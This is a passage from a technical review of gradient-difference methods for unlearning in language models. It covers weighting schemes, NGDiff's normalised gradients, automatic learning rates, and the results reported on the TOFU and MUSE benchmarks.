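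Pareto optimality is also the wrong target in some respects. If only one model has the lowest possible retain loss, that model is Pareto optimal even if it can reproduce the whole forget set. Bu and colleagues give perfect memorisation of both sets as an example of a useless optimum. The retrained model is probably not Pareto optimal. It predicts the forget set moderately well because it has learned ordinary language, so a model with the same retain loss and a much higher forget loss would dominate it. That dominating model would do worse on forget quality and privacy, which are measured against the retrained model.

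### Fixed weights on TOFU and MUSE

The equal-weight runs by Bu and colleagues described above are part of a comparison of three values of $c$ on TOFU's 10 per cent split. Each cell gives verbatim memory of the forget set, then utility. Both were about 1.00 before unlearning.

| Model | $c = 0.9$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
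| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.52 |

The criteria for success are memory below 0.1 and utility of at least 70 per cent of the original, and none of the fifteen runs meets both. Setting $c = 0.9$ is too cautious for Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B but too aggressive for Falcon-1B and GPT2-XL. A good value, if one exists, lies between 0.5 and 0.9 for the first pair and above 0.9 for the second. Mistral-7B looks like the worst case for fixed weights, because at $c = 0.1$ it had lost half its utility and still reproduced much of the forget set.

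The best weight depends on the data as well. Equal weights hardly affected Mistral-7B's utility on TOFU but reduced it to zero on MUSE News. At $c = 0.9$, Mistral-7B's verbatim memory of the news fell from 0.58 to 0.18 and its utility from 0.41 to 0.34, while Llama-2-7B forgot almost nothing. In a small experiment on image classification, by contrast, all three values of $c$ removed the unwanted class completely and gave similar accuracy on the other classes.

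These results are strong evidence against any default value of $c$, but weaker evidence against a well-tuned one. Three weights and three learning rates make a sparse grid, the kind that Xin and colleagues found unreliable. Bu and colleagues also ran Phi-1.5 at $c = 0.7$, where it forgot effectively but did not keep its utility above 0.75. Many values remain untested, particularly above 0.9.

Other researchers have ended up with very different weights. *LACUNA* (2026) reports separate searches for two OLMo models. For a method with the GradDiff loss, the chosen ratio of retain weight to forget weight was 0.2 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These ratios correspond to $c \approx 0.17$ and $c \approx 0.33$, so forgetting counted for more than retaining in both cases. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) searched ratios from 0.5 to 10, a range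 that excludes 0.2. *GRACE* (2026) skips the search and sets both weights to 1 in all its experiments. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tunes the weight and the learning rate together, which seems the fairer way to treat GradDiff as a baseline.

### What tuning costs

Training loss is a poor guide for comparing the models a search produces. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, found that when Llama-3.2-1B was unlearning on TOFU, the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. The experimenter therefore has to evaluate each finished model. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a widely used benchmark suite, recommends choosing settings by the harmonic mean of a memorisation score and a utility score. It advises against measures that need a retrained model, since a developer would not have one. This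 is realistic, but without a retrained model it is hard to know how much forgetting is enough.

For small models the search is quick. Yang and colleagues report that one GradDiff run on the 10 per cent split of TOFU takes about 10.5 minutes for Llama-3.2-1B, and a full evaluation another 2.7 minutes. Trying seven weights at each of three learning rates would thus take about 4.6 hours. But the chosen settings often transfer poorly to another model or dataset, so the developer may have to repeat the search, and a run on a much larger model takes far more compute.

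Yang and colleagues propose to avoid some of this by averaging the parameters of models that already exist. Their method starts with the original model $\theta_0$ and an unlearned model $\theta_1$ and evaluates mixtures

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_1,$$

using something like a binary search to find a good $a$. It then mixes the result with a second unlearned model in the same way. No mixture needs further training, and they report that this makes the selection of settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient. The coefficient $a$ controls the balance between forgetting and retention much as $c$ does, but the experimenter can change it after training.

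### Weights that change during training

A weight can also change from step to step. Bu and colleagues write several methods as choices of $c_t$ in a single update,

$$u_t = c_t\,g_R - (1-c_t)\,g_F.$$

This is dynamic scalarisation. Loss normalisation (LossNorm), for example, divides each loss by its current value, which amounts to

$$\frac{c_t}{1-c_t} = \frac{L_F}{L_R}.$$

If both losses start at 0.01, then $c_t = 0.5$. Once $L_F$ has risen to 4.6 with $L_R$ unchanged, $c_t$ is 0.998. Up to an overall factor, the update is $g_R/L_R - g_F/L_F$. Since $g/L$ is the gradient of $\log L$, LossNorm is plain gradient descent on the fixed objective $\log L_R - \log L_F$.

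The logarithm weakens the forgetting term by dividing its gradient by the loss. In the two-token example, the gradient then falls from 1.41 to 0.30 instead of growing a hundredfold. But $\log L_F$ still has no upper limit, so LossNorm slows the runaway process but does not stop it.

Random loss weighting (RLW) draws two numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from a standard normal distribution at each step and sets $c_t = e^{a_1}/(e^{a_1}+e^{a_2})$. This weight averages 0.5 and falls between 0.2 and 0.8 about two thirds of the time. With small steps, RLW should therefore behave like GradDiff with added noise, and there is little reason to expect it to fix GradDiff's problems. On the overlapping digits, Gama and Grassi found RLW slightly worse than equal weights.

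IMTL-G, a form of impartial multi-task learning, chooses the update that makes the same angle with the gradient of each objective, here $g_R$ and $-g_F$. The formula that Bu and colleagues give looks complicated, but a common factor of $1-\cos\phi$ cancels and leaves

$$c_t = \frac{\|g_F\|}{\|g_F\|+\|g_R\|}.$$

The weight on the forgetting gradient shrinks as that gradient gets longer, and the two weighted gradients always have equal length. NGDiff chooses the same $c_t$ and differs only in the length of the step, although Bu and colleagues list the two methods separately. PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of the gradients, also fits the general formula.

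These weights can change a lot during unlearning. If the forgetting gradient grows from the length of the retain gradient to 100 times that length, IMTL-G raises $c_t$ from 0.5 to 0.99. Part of the case for fixed weights in translation was that the dynamic weights hardly changed, which would not be true here. A single fixed value would be either too cautious early in the run or too aggressive later.

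Bu and colleagues claim in their Theorem 3 that all these methods end at a Pareto optimal model if $c_t$ converges. Let $c$ be the limit of the weights and $\theta^*$ the limit of the parameters. They reason that the update must vanish there, so that

$$c\,g_R(\theta^*) - (1-c)\,g_F(\theta^*) = 0.$$

A minimiser of the weighted sum satisfies the same equation, and from this they conclude that $\theta^*$ is Pareto optimal. But the equation also holds at local minima, saddle points and maxima. Suppose $L_R$ has a shallow valley and a deeper one, and $L_F$ is the same throughout both. Training can settle at the bottom of the shallow valley, where the equation holds, even though a model at the bottom of the deeper valley dominates the result. Kurin and colleagues correctly state that no small step from a Pareto optimal model improves every objective, but that a model can have this weaker property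 without being Pareto optimal.

The theorem has other gaps. It allows $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, where the earlier proof fails, and it assumes that the parameters converge, which an unbounded loss may prevent. It also doesn't apply to RLW, whose weights never converge. Dynamic weights may still work well, but the case for them has to rest on experiments.

LossNorm is the only one of these three methods in the main TOFU comparison, and its results are mixed. It did best on Mistral-7B, where it lowered verbatim memory to 0.26 and kept utility at 0.93, both far better than with $c = 0.1$. On Llama-2-7B it forgot as much as GradDiff with equal weights but kept less utility (0.26 against 0.32). On GPT2-XL its results were almost the same as with $c = 0.9$. On Phi-1.5 it kept utility at 0.75 but forgot little, leaving verbatim memory at 0.43.

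On Falcon-1B, LossNorm kept more utility than NGDiff (0.52 against 0.43), but it also kept slightly more verbatim memory (0.06 against 0.02) and had a worse truth ratio on the retained authors. The fixed weight $c = 0.9$ roughly matched NGDiff on memory and utility, so at least on this model, a dynamic weight had no clear advantage over a fixed one. In the image experiments, LossNorm kept less accuracy than any of the three fixed weights.

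### Scheduled weights in a public competition

A competition offers a fairer comparison in one respect, because each team tunes its own method. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked teams to make OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters forget invented stories, invented personal details and real biographies. They ran each team's code on data the team had not seen. The final score was the mean of three numbers: a combined measure of forgetting and retention, a privacy score based on a membership test, and accuracy on MMLU. For the larger model, an entry had to keep at least 75 per cent of the original MMLU accuracy to qualify.

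Kulkarni, Goharian and Frieder (2025), in *GUIR at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, entered a method with weights that follow a timetable. At step $i$ they used

$$w_{\text{forget}} = \alpha - \frac{i}{k}, \qquad w_{\text{retain}} = \beta + \frac{i}{k},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the starting weights and $k$ sets the pace. The forget weight applies to gradient ascent and to a second loss that trains the model on similar but false answers. The retain weight applies to a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Unlike LossNorm, this schedule takes no account of how much the model has actually forgotten.

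The entry scored 0.308, compared with 0.188 for the organisers' only baseline that met the MMLU requirement. It kept nearly all of the model's MMLU accuracy, but its privacy score was 0.000, which means the membership test perfectly separated the forgotten texts from unseen ones. Kulkarni and colleagues report no run with constant weights, so the result gives no real support for the schedule itself.

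The winning team, AILS-NTUA, scored 0.706 on the same model with GradDiff and LoRA. It mixed small portions of the forget set with a large sample of retain texts. If the loss is an average over such a mixture, more retain text has the same effect as a larger $c$, so the winners may have tuned the weight through their choice of data. They also changed other things, including which layers to train, and the overview does not separate the effects of these changes. The organisers disqualified an entry that scored slightly higher, 0.711, with a reweighted GradDiff on the first five layers, because its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275, below the required 0.371.

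## The case for normalising the two gradients

If the gradients change in length as the model forgets, a fixed weight suits only one stage of a run. Bu and colleagues instead propose normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), which divides each gradient by its own length at every step. The forgetting gradient then cannot dominate the update, however long it becomes.

### One step of NGDiff

The update direction is

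$$u = \frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|} - \frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}.$$

Both fractions have length 1, so $u$ points halfway between $g_R$ and $-g_F$. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of retain texts and compute $L_R$ and its gradient $g_R$.
2. Run it on a batch of forget texts and compute $L_F$ and its gradient $g_F$.
3. Divide each gradient by its own length, measured over all the trainable parameters together.
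4. Subtract the second result from the first and replace $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta u$.

In the general formula for dynamic weights, this corresponds to

$$c_t = \frac{1/\|g_R\|}{1/\|g_R\| + 1/\|g_F\|} = \frac{\|g_F\|}{\|g_R\| + \|g_F\|},$$

which is also the weight in IMTL-G. The weighted sum $c_t\,g_R - (1-c_t)\,g_F$ equals $\gamma u$, where

$$\gamma = \left(\frac{1}{\|g_R\|} + \frac{1}{\|g_F\|}\right)^{-1}.$$

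NGDiff drops the factor $\gamma$, so its steps do not get shorter when one of the gradients does.

Multiplying either loss by a constant leaves $u$ unchanged, so users no longer have to tune the ratio $\lambda$ as they do in GradDiff. Bu and colleagues also note that no loss function has $u$ as its gradient, so experimenters must track $L_R$ and $L_F$ separately instead of a single training objective.

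### What the formula guarantees

To first order, an NGDiff step never raises the retain loss and never lowers the forget loss. Bu and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 4 with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $g_R^\top g_F \le \|g_R\|\,\|g_F\|$. For the retain loss,

$$g_R^\top u = \|g_R\| - \frac{g_R^\top g_F}{\|g_F\|} \;\ge\; \|g_R\| - \|g_R\| = 0,$$

and the same argument with the roles exchanged gives $g_F^\top u \le 0$. In terms of the angle $\phi$ between the gradients, the estimated changes are

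$$\Delta L_R \approx -\eta\,\|g_R\|\,(1-\cos\phi), \qquad \Delta L_F \approx \eta\,\|g_F\|\,(1-\cos\phi).$$

Both changes are zero if the gradients point in the same direction, because then $u = 0$. The lemma does not cover a zero gradient, which cannot be normalised.

Suppose that $\|g_R\| = 0.1$, $\|g_F\| = 10$ and $\cos\phi = 0.2$, so that $g_R^\top g_F = 0.2$. For plain GradDiff,

$$g_R^\top(g_R - g_F) = 0.01 - 0.2 = -0.19,$$

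and the retain loss rises by about $0.19\,\eta$. For NGDiff,

$$g_R^\top u = 0.1 - \frac{0.2}{10} = 0.08,$$

and the retain loss falls by about $0.08\,\eta$. The forget loss rises in both cases, by $99.8\,\eta$ and $8\,\eta$. Most of that difference comes from the length of the step, since the plain update is about eight times as long. If both steps had the same length, NGDiff would raise the forget loss about 63 per cent as fast as GradDiff.

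A fixed weight could also have protected the retain loss in this example. When $\cos\phi$ is positive, the retain loss does not rise and the forget loss does not fall, to first order, as long as

$$\frac{\|g_F\|}{\|g_R\|}\cos\phi \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_F\|}{\|g_R\|}\cdot\frac{1}{\cos\phi}.$$

Here the safe values of the ratio $c/(1-c)$ run from 20 to 500. GradDiff with $c = 0.9$ has a ratio of only 9, so it would still raise the retain loss. NGDiff has a ratio of 100, which is the geometric mean of the two limits, and this remains true however the gradients change. If both gradients had length 0.1 earlier in the run, with the same angle between them, the safe ratios then ran from 0.2 to 5, so no fixed weight is safe at both points.

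### Larger steps and Adam

The lemma concerns the first-order estimate, and a real step has a definite length. In Theorem 5, Bu and colleagues show that a sufficiently small learning rate lowers $L_R$ and raises $L_F$ unless the gradients are parallel. They then extend the result to larger steps, on the condition that both losses curve upward along $u$. Apart from terms beyond the second order, the result holds for every learning rate in the range

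$$0 < \eta < \frac{2\,g_R^\top u}{u^\top H_R\,u}.$$

The condition on the forget loss matters because a forget loss that curved downward could fall again after a long step. If the retain loss curved downward, a longer step would only lower it further, so $\eta$ would have no upper limit. Bu and colleagues found upward curvature in most iterations but not all, and they suggest leaving the learning rate unchanged when the condition fails.

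The upper limit has a simpler form. Let $\kappa = u^\top H_R\,u/\|u\|^2$ be the curvature of the retain loss along the update. Since $\|u\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\phi$, the angle cancels and the condition becomes

$$\eta < \frac{\|g_R\|}{\kappa}.$$

The largest harmless learning rate under NGDiff does not depend on the length of the forgetting gradient, whereas under plain GradDiff a forgetting gradient ten times as long lowered that rate by a factor of a hundred. NGDiff's limit still depends on the retain gradient, and it approaches zero as the model comes to fit the retain set perfectly.

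The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, because it assumes plain gradient steps and Bu and colleagues trained with Adam. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which can turn a direction that lowers the retain loss into one that raises it. For example, a model with two parameters might have $g_R = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $g_F = (0.28, 0.96)$. Both gradients have length 1, so $u = g_R - g_F = (0.32, -0.16)$. Since $g_R^\top u = 0.064$ is positive, a plain gradient step lowers the retain loss. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of $u$ and moves both parameters by the same amount, which gives the direction $(1, -1)$. Its inner product with $g_R$ is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so the retain loss rises.

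Adam also makes the steps much longer. Bu and colleagues argue that the theorem's error terms are negligible because the learning rate is about $10^{-4}$. A plain NGDiff step at that rate is at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ long. But Adam can move each parameter by about $10^{-4}$, which over a billion parameters gives a step of length about 3. The theorem therefore explains why normalisation is sensible, but the evidence that it works with Adam has to come from the benchmarks.

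### Earlier methods that balance gradients

The formula predates its use in unlearning. Katrutsa, Merkulov and colleagues (2020), in *Follow the bisector*, minimise two losses along the direction $g_1/\|g_1\| + g_2/\|g_2\|$, which becomes NGDiff's direction when $g_1 = g_R$ and $g_2 = -g_F$. They wanted each loss to fall by the same amount relative to the length of its gradient, so that a loss measured on a larger scale would not dominate.

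One of their tests used a set of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They treated the losses on honest and fraudulent transactions as two objectives. At a learning rate of 0.001, a model trained on the unweighted sum of the losses correctly classified 89.5 per cent of the frauds and 98.4 per cent of the honest transactions. With ten times the weight on fraud, the figures were 96.6 and 83.7 per cent. The bisector gave 91.8 and 95.3 per cent without requiring a choice of weight, though it took 150 epochs instead of 30.

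Unlike NGDiff, this method keeps the factor $\gamma$, which is always smaller than the norm of the shorter gradient. In the example above, $\gamma$ is about 0.1, which may be why training was slow. The effect would be worse in unlearning, because a freshly fine-tuned model has a very short retain gradient, and $\gamma$ would make the steps tiny before the model had forgotten anything.

GradNorm is a better-known way to balance gradients. In *GradNorm* (2017), Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues adjust the task weights during training until the tasks' gradients have suitable lengths, and report results as good as those from an exhaustive search over fixed weights. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains that GradNorm aims to give the tasks gradients of similar length and to make them progress at the same pace.

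Bu and colleagues write out a version for unlearning. It starts with weights $w_R = w_F = 1$ and measures the gradients on one shared layer. For each task $i$ it computes a relative loss

$$r_i = \frac{L_i(t)/L_i(0)}{\text{average of } L_j(t)/L_j(0) \text{ over both tasks}}.$$

GradNorm sets the target length for each gradient to the average length times $r_i^\alpha$, where the experimenter chooses $\alpha$. A separate gradient step then adjusts the loss weights to bring the gradient lengths closer to these targets, and the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 2. NGDiff sets its weights directly from the lengths, so it needs neither $\alpha$ nor a learning rate for the weights. Bu and colleagues count two backward passes per step for NGDiff and three for GradNorm.

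GradNorm has a more basic problem here, which Bu and colleagues don't mention. The factor $r_i$ gives more weight to a task whose loss has fallen less than the others, on the assumption that it is lagging behind. But in unlearning, a high forget loss means that forgetting has succeeded. If $L_F$ rises from 0.01 to 4.6 while $L_R$ stays the same, then $r_F$ is 460 times $r_R$. With $\alpha = 1$, GradNorm would aim for a forgetting gradient 460 times as long as the retain gradient, which is the imbalance that normalisation should remove. Redefining $r_F$ or setting $\alpha = 0$ could fix this, but with $\alpha = 0$ GradNorm learns by small adjustments what NGDiff computes exactly. Bu and colleagues compare the two algorithms only in theory and include no GradNorm results in their benchmark tables.

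### Results on TOFU

Bu and colleagues tested NGDiff on the five models and the 10 per cent split described in the last section. They first fine-tuned each model for 25 epochs. During unlearning, they trained all the parameters of the three smaller models but used LoRA with rank 8 for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The truth ratio here is for questions about the retained authors, and higher is better.

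| Model | Verbatim memory, NGDiff | Utility, NGDiff | Truth ratio before unlearning | Truth ratio, GradDiff ($c = 0.5$) | Truth ratio, NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.024 | 0.747 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.353 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.021 | 0.428 | 0.408 | 0.244 | 0.354 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.046 | 0.792 | 0.412 | 0.278 | 0.399 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.002 | 0.724 | 0.490 | 0.364 | 0.334 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.009 | 0.996 | 0.344 | 0.366 | 0.379 |

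NGDiff met the criteria for both memory and utility on four of the five models, while none of the 25 runs with other methods met both. The result is most striking on Mistral-7B, where no fixed weight had worked well.

On Llama-2-7B, NGDiff scored 0.002 on verbatim memory and 0.724 on utility, against 0.011 and 0.324 for equal-weight GradDiff. Bu and colleagues describe this as "40% higher model utility", and the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats the figure, but the difference is 40 percentage points, so utility was more than twice as high. NGDiff's truth ratio on this model was slightly lower than GradDiff's and just under the 70 per cent of the original that the paper requires for success. NGDiff met all the paper's criteria only on Phi-1.5, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B.

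Falcon-1B kept only 0.428 of its utility, and even Phi-1.5 lost a quarter. Such drops would be unexpected if the retain loss had never risen at any step. Utility was measured by word overlap in generated answers, so it could fall without the retain loss rising, but it seems more likely that the first-order guarantee did not hold with large steps, Adam and small batches.

NGDiff adjusted its learning rate automatically in these runs, while the other methods used tuned fixed rates, so the results don't isolate the effect of the update direction. With a fixed rate on Phi-1.5, NGDiff reached a verbatim memory of 0.02 and a utility of 0.61. That utility is lower than the 0.75 it reached with the automatic rate, but about twice the 0.31 of equal-weight GradDiff. Normalisation therefore seems to account for much of the improvement on this model.

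The very low memory scores are only partly a good sign. Llama-2-7B's score of 0.002 is far below the 0.36 it had before training on the authors, which probably means the model no longer gives ordinary answers to the questions. NGDiff limits the length of the forgetting term but never switches it off, and the forget loss keeps rising as long as training continues. Bu and colleagues report neither TOFU's forget quality nor any other comparison with a retrained model.

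In the image experiments, NGDiff also removed the unwanted class completely. With ten classes, accuracy on the other nine was 93.1 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent before unlearning and 83.0 per cent for the best fixed weight. With a hundred classes, it was 70.1 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for the best fixed weight.

### Results on MUSE News

The results on real news articles are much less even. Each cell gives verbatim memory, knowledge memory and utility, in that order.

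| Model | Before unlearning | GradDiff, $c = 0.9$ | GradDiff, $c = 0.5$ | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.561 / 0.755 / 0.646 | 0.555 / 0.717 / 0.641 | 0.043 / 0.287 / 0.275 | 0.036 / 0.455 / 0.556 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.578 / 0.416 / 0.411 | 0.177 / 0.257 / 0.339 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.098 / 0.165 / 0.354 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.018 / 0.030 / 0.372 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.277 | 0.012 / 0.002 / 0.061 | 0.004 / 0.023 / 0.001 |
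| Falcon-1B | 0.204 / 0.232 / 0.386 | 0.132 / 0.078 / 0.214 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.087 / 0.025 |

NGDiff did well on the two larger models. It removed nearly all of Llama-2-7B's verbatim memory while keeping 86 per cent of the model's utility, and on Mistral-7B it beat $c = 0.9$ on all three measures.

The smaller models lost almost all their utility, which fell to 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and 0.025 for Falcon-1B. Bu and colleagues put these results in an appendix and write in the main text that "NGDiff still performs well" on these models. They point out, reasonably, that the small models had not learned the articles properly. Phi-1.5 had a verbatim memory of only 0.018, so there was hardly anything to remove. But this makes the loss of utility worse, since the model lost so much in order to forget almost nothing. GradDiff with $c = 0.9$ had better scores than NGDiff on all three measures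 for Phi-1.5, which is the clearest counterexample to the claim that normalisation makes tuning unnecessary.

GradDiff with equal weights and LossNorm have identical scores on all three measures for Phi-1.5, so the appendix may contain an error. None of the tables reports variation across random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the unevenness in the results is due to chance. Other researchers have still adopted NGDiff, and the benchmark *LUME* (2025) includes it as a baseline.

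### Steps that do not shrink

The collapse of the small models suggests looking at what normalisation throws away. The length of the update is

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\phi},$$

which is 1.41 for orthogonal gradients and 2 for opposite ones. It depends only on the angle. In ordinary gradient descent, a model near a good solution has a short gradient and so takes short steps. An NGDiff step is as long near a good solution as anywhere else, unless the two gradients happen to line up.

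If the retain loss is a bowl with the same curvature $\kappa$ in every direction, the retain gradient at distance $d$ from the bottom has length $\kappa d$, and the condition $\eta < \|g_R\|/\kappa$ becomes $\eta < d$. The retain loss therefore stops falling once the model is within about $\eta$ of the bottom. This hardly matters for plain steps. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the retain loss at that distance is only $5 \times 10^{-6}$ above its minimum. With Adam, the steps can be thousands of times longer, so the gap may not be negligible.

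However, Adam's steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient for any method, so GradDiff with Adam has the same weakness as NGDiff. Normalising also helps when the learning rate is too high. *Two Sides of One Coin* (2023), which analyses optimisers that adapt their own step size, shows that dividing by the gradient's length stops a badly chosen initial step size from making the gradient explode. A learning rate that falls as the model approaches a good solution would address the rest of the objection, and Bu and colleagues pair NGDiff with an automatic rate partly for this reason.

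### Noise in a short retain gradient

A gradient from one batch differs from the gradient over the whole retain set. The difference matters most when the true gradient is short, because dividing by a small length magnifies the error along with the signal. *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD* (Cutkosky and Mehta, 2020) gives an example with one parameter, whose gradient is 0.1 in nine batches out of ten and −0.9 in the tenth. The average is zero, so the parameter should stay where it is. After normalisation the gradients are +1 and −1, which average 0.8 over the ten batches, and the parameter drifts steadily away.

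The same effect can reverse the result of the earlier worked example. There the retain gradient had length 0.1. Now add batch noise of length 1 at right angles to both gradients. The normalised retain gradient consists almost entirely of noise, and only about a tenth of it points in the right direction. For the true retain gradient $g_R$, the inner product with the update is now

$$\frac{0.01}{1.005} - 0.02 \approx -0.01,$$

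and the loss on the full retain set rises. Lemma 4 still holds for the loss on the batch, but that is not the loss anyone wants to protect. Even so, NGDiff does less harm than plain GradDiff here. For steps of the same length, the retain loss rises about two fifths as fast.

Noise of this size is plausible in unlearning. After many epochs of fine-tuning, the average retain gradient is close to zero, but the gradients of individual texts may still point in many directions. *Two Sides of One Coin* shows that normalised training without momentum can't bring the gradient arbitrarily close to zero unless the noise is small.

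Larger batches reduce the noise but require more computation. Cutkosky and Mehta use less by keeping a running average of the gradients, known as momentum, and normalising that average. They prove that, even without large batches, normalised training then converges at the same rate as ordinary training. The averaging has to come before the normalising, but Adam, as Bu and colleagues used it, averages updates that NGDiff has already normalised. In the single-parameter example, this would average +1 and −1 and still give a drift of 0.8. To get the benefit, one would have to keep separate running averages of $g_R$ and $g_F$ and normalise those, which takes extra memory.

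Another common safeguard is to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the length before dividing. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) does this when it ranks layers by the ratio $\|g_F\|/(\|g_R\| + \epsilon)$ to decide which ones to change. In NGDiff, the retain term would become $g_R/(\|g_R\|+\epsilon)$, so the term and its noise would shrink toward zero as the retain gradient vanished. But this would also weaken the guarantee. At $\cos\phi = 0.2$, by the first-order estimate, the retain loss can rise once $\|g_R\|$ is less than a quarter of $\epsilon$.

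### Normalising only the forgetting gradient

MUDMAN, a 2025 method designed to make forgotten knowledge hard to relearn, normalises for the opposite reason. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* reports that forgetting gradients shrink late in the run. The method divides the forgetting gradient by its length to keep forgetting at constant strength, but leaves the retain gradient unnormalised and gives it a separate learning rate. The forgetting gradient may shrink because MUDMAN takes it from a copy of the model that keeps retraining on the forget set. This copy predicts the forget texts well, and gradient ascent is weakest where predictions are good.

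The evidence for this kind of normalisation comes from an experiment in which researchers made a model forget Python code, retrained it briefly on the code, and then measured its loss on the code. They tuned each variant with an automatic search of 600 trials, rejecting any trial that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. The final forget loss was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with it. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since each variant had its own search. But the model had only 14 million parameters, and on larger models, up to 1 billion, normalisation helped in most settings but not all.

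The same experiments compared using one length for the whole gradient, as NGDiff does, with using a separate length for each module of the network. A possible reason to prefer separate lengths is that Garg and colleagues found the weights growing fastest in the feedforward layers, but the MUDMAN paper warns that separate lengths can inflate the gradients of modules that ought to change very little. Its result with separate lengths was 7.61, lower than with a single length, though the paper describes the differences between the variants as unclear.

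MUDMAN's separate learning rates let the experimenter decide how much forgetting counts relative to retention, but NGDiff has no such setting. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) argues against all methods that try to give the two tasks equal progress. It treats retention as the main objective and forgetting as a secondary one that must not harm it. Multiplying NGDiff's normalised retain gradient by a weight $w > 1$ would favour retention, and the forget loss would still rise, to first order, as long as $w < 1/\cos\phi$. The weight must stay below 5 when $\cos\phi = 0.2$ but below about 1.1 when $\cos\phi = 0.9$, so there is least room to favour retention when the forget and retain sets are most alike.

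## The case for a learning rate that sets itself

NGDiff determines the direction of each update, but someone still has to choose the learning rate. Bu and colleagues tried several fixed rates with NGDiff on Phi-1.5 and TOFU and found only a narrow usable range. At $10^{-5}$ the model kept reproducing the answers it was meant to forget. At $10^{-4}$ its ROUGE-L score on the retained authors fell from 100 to about 50 per cent. They therefore let the training program set the rate from measurements of the retain loss. *Gradient descent with generalized Newton's method* (Bu and Xu, 2024) had proposed this rule for ordinary training under the name GeN, and the version for unlearning is called AutoLR.

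### Why one rate does not suit every run

Because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, the learning rate largely determines how much a model has forgotten when the run ends. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) applies ascent to part of a model to try to remove its ability to solve certain mathematics problems. The model solved 45 of the 150 problems before unlearning, and 41 after unlearning at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, 37 at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 28 at $10^{-5}$. The highest rate also did more damage to other abilities. Repeated runs at the middle rate gave 37, 37 and 41, so only the highest rate clearly differs from the others.

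The right rate also depends on the model's history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares models that learned the same texts in different orders, and finds that those that learned the forget set last were the slowest to forget it. This was true at every rate tried for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only at the higher rates for a Llama model. The finding counts against the suspicion that recently learned text is easier to remove, at least when all of the learning happens in fine-tuning. A developer who tunes the rate on one model therefore can't assume that it will suit another with the same architecture and training data.

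An automatic learning rate can work only if a good rate exists for the direction in which the model is moving, and for some methods there may be none. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, tests two methods at a range of learning rates. The first, which reverses the gradient on the forget set, reached the forgetting target only at rates that pushed general knowledge well below the target set for it. The second never reached the forgetting target, and higher rates only did more damage.

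### Fitting a parabola to the retain loss

Let $d$ be the direction of a step, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta - \eta d$. The second-order expansion of the retain loss is

$$L_R(\theta - \eta d) \approx L_R(\theta) - \eta\, g_R^\top d + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, d^\top H_R\, d.$$

As a function of $\eta$ this is a parabola. Its derivative is $-g_R^\top d + \eta\, d^\top H_R\, d$, which is zero at

$$\eta^* = \frac{g_R^\top d}{d^\top H_R\, d}.$$

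If the curvature $d^\top H_R\, d$ is positive, the retain loss is lowest at this rate. This rate is half the largest harmless rate in Theorem 5, so the estimate can be almost double the correct rate without the step raising the retain loss.

The matrix $H_R$ has an entry for every pair of parameters, which makes $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Fortunately, the formula needs only the slope and the curvature along $d$. To estimate them, the program moves the parameters a short distance $\xi$ each way along $d$ and computes the retain loss there. These are two extra forward passes (runs of the model that compute a loss but no gradient). Writing $L_-$, $L_0$ and $L_+$ for the losses at $\theta - \xi d$, $\theta$ and $\theta + \xi d$,

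$$g_R^\top d \approx \frac{L_+ - L_-}{2\xi}, \qquad d^\top H_R\, d \approx \frac{L_+ - 2L_0 + L_-}{\xi^2}.$$

Suppose that $\xi = 0.0001$ and the three losses are 0.0990, 0.1000 and 0.1012. Then the slope is $0.0022/0.0002 = 11$, the curvature is $0.0002/10^{-8} = 20{,}000$, and

$$\eta^* = \frac{11}{20{,}000} = 0.00055.$$

According to the parabola, this step lowers the retain loss from 0.1000 to about 0.0970. A step twice as long would bring it back to 0.1000.

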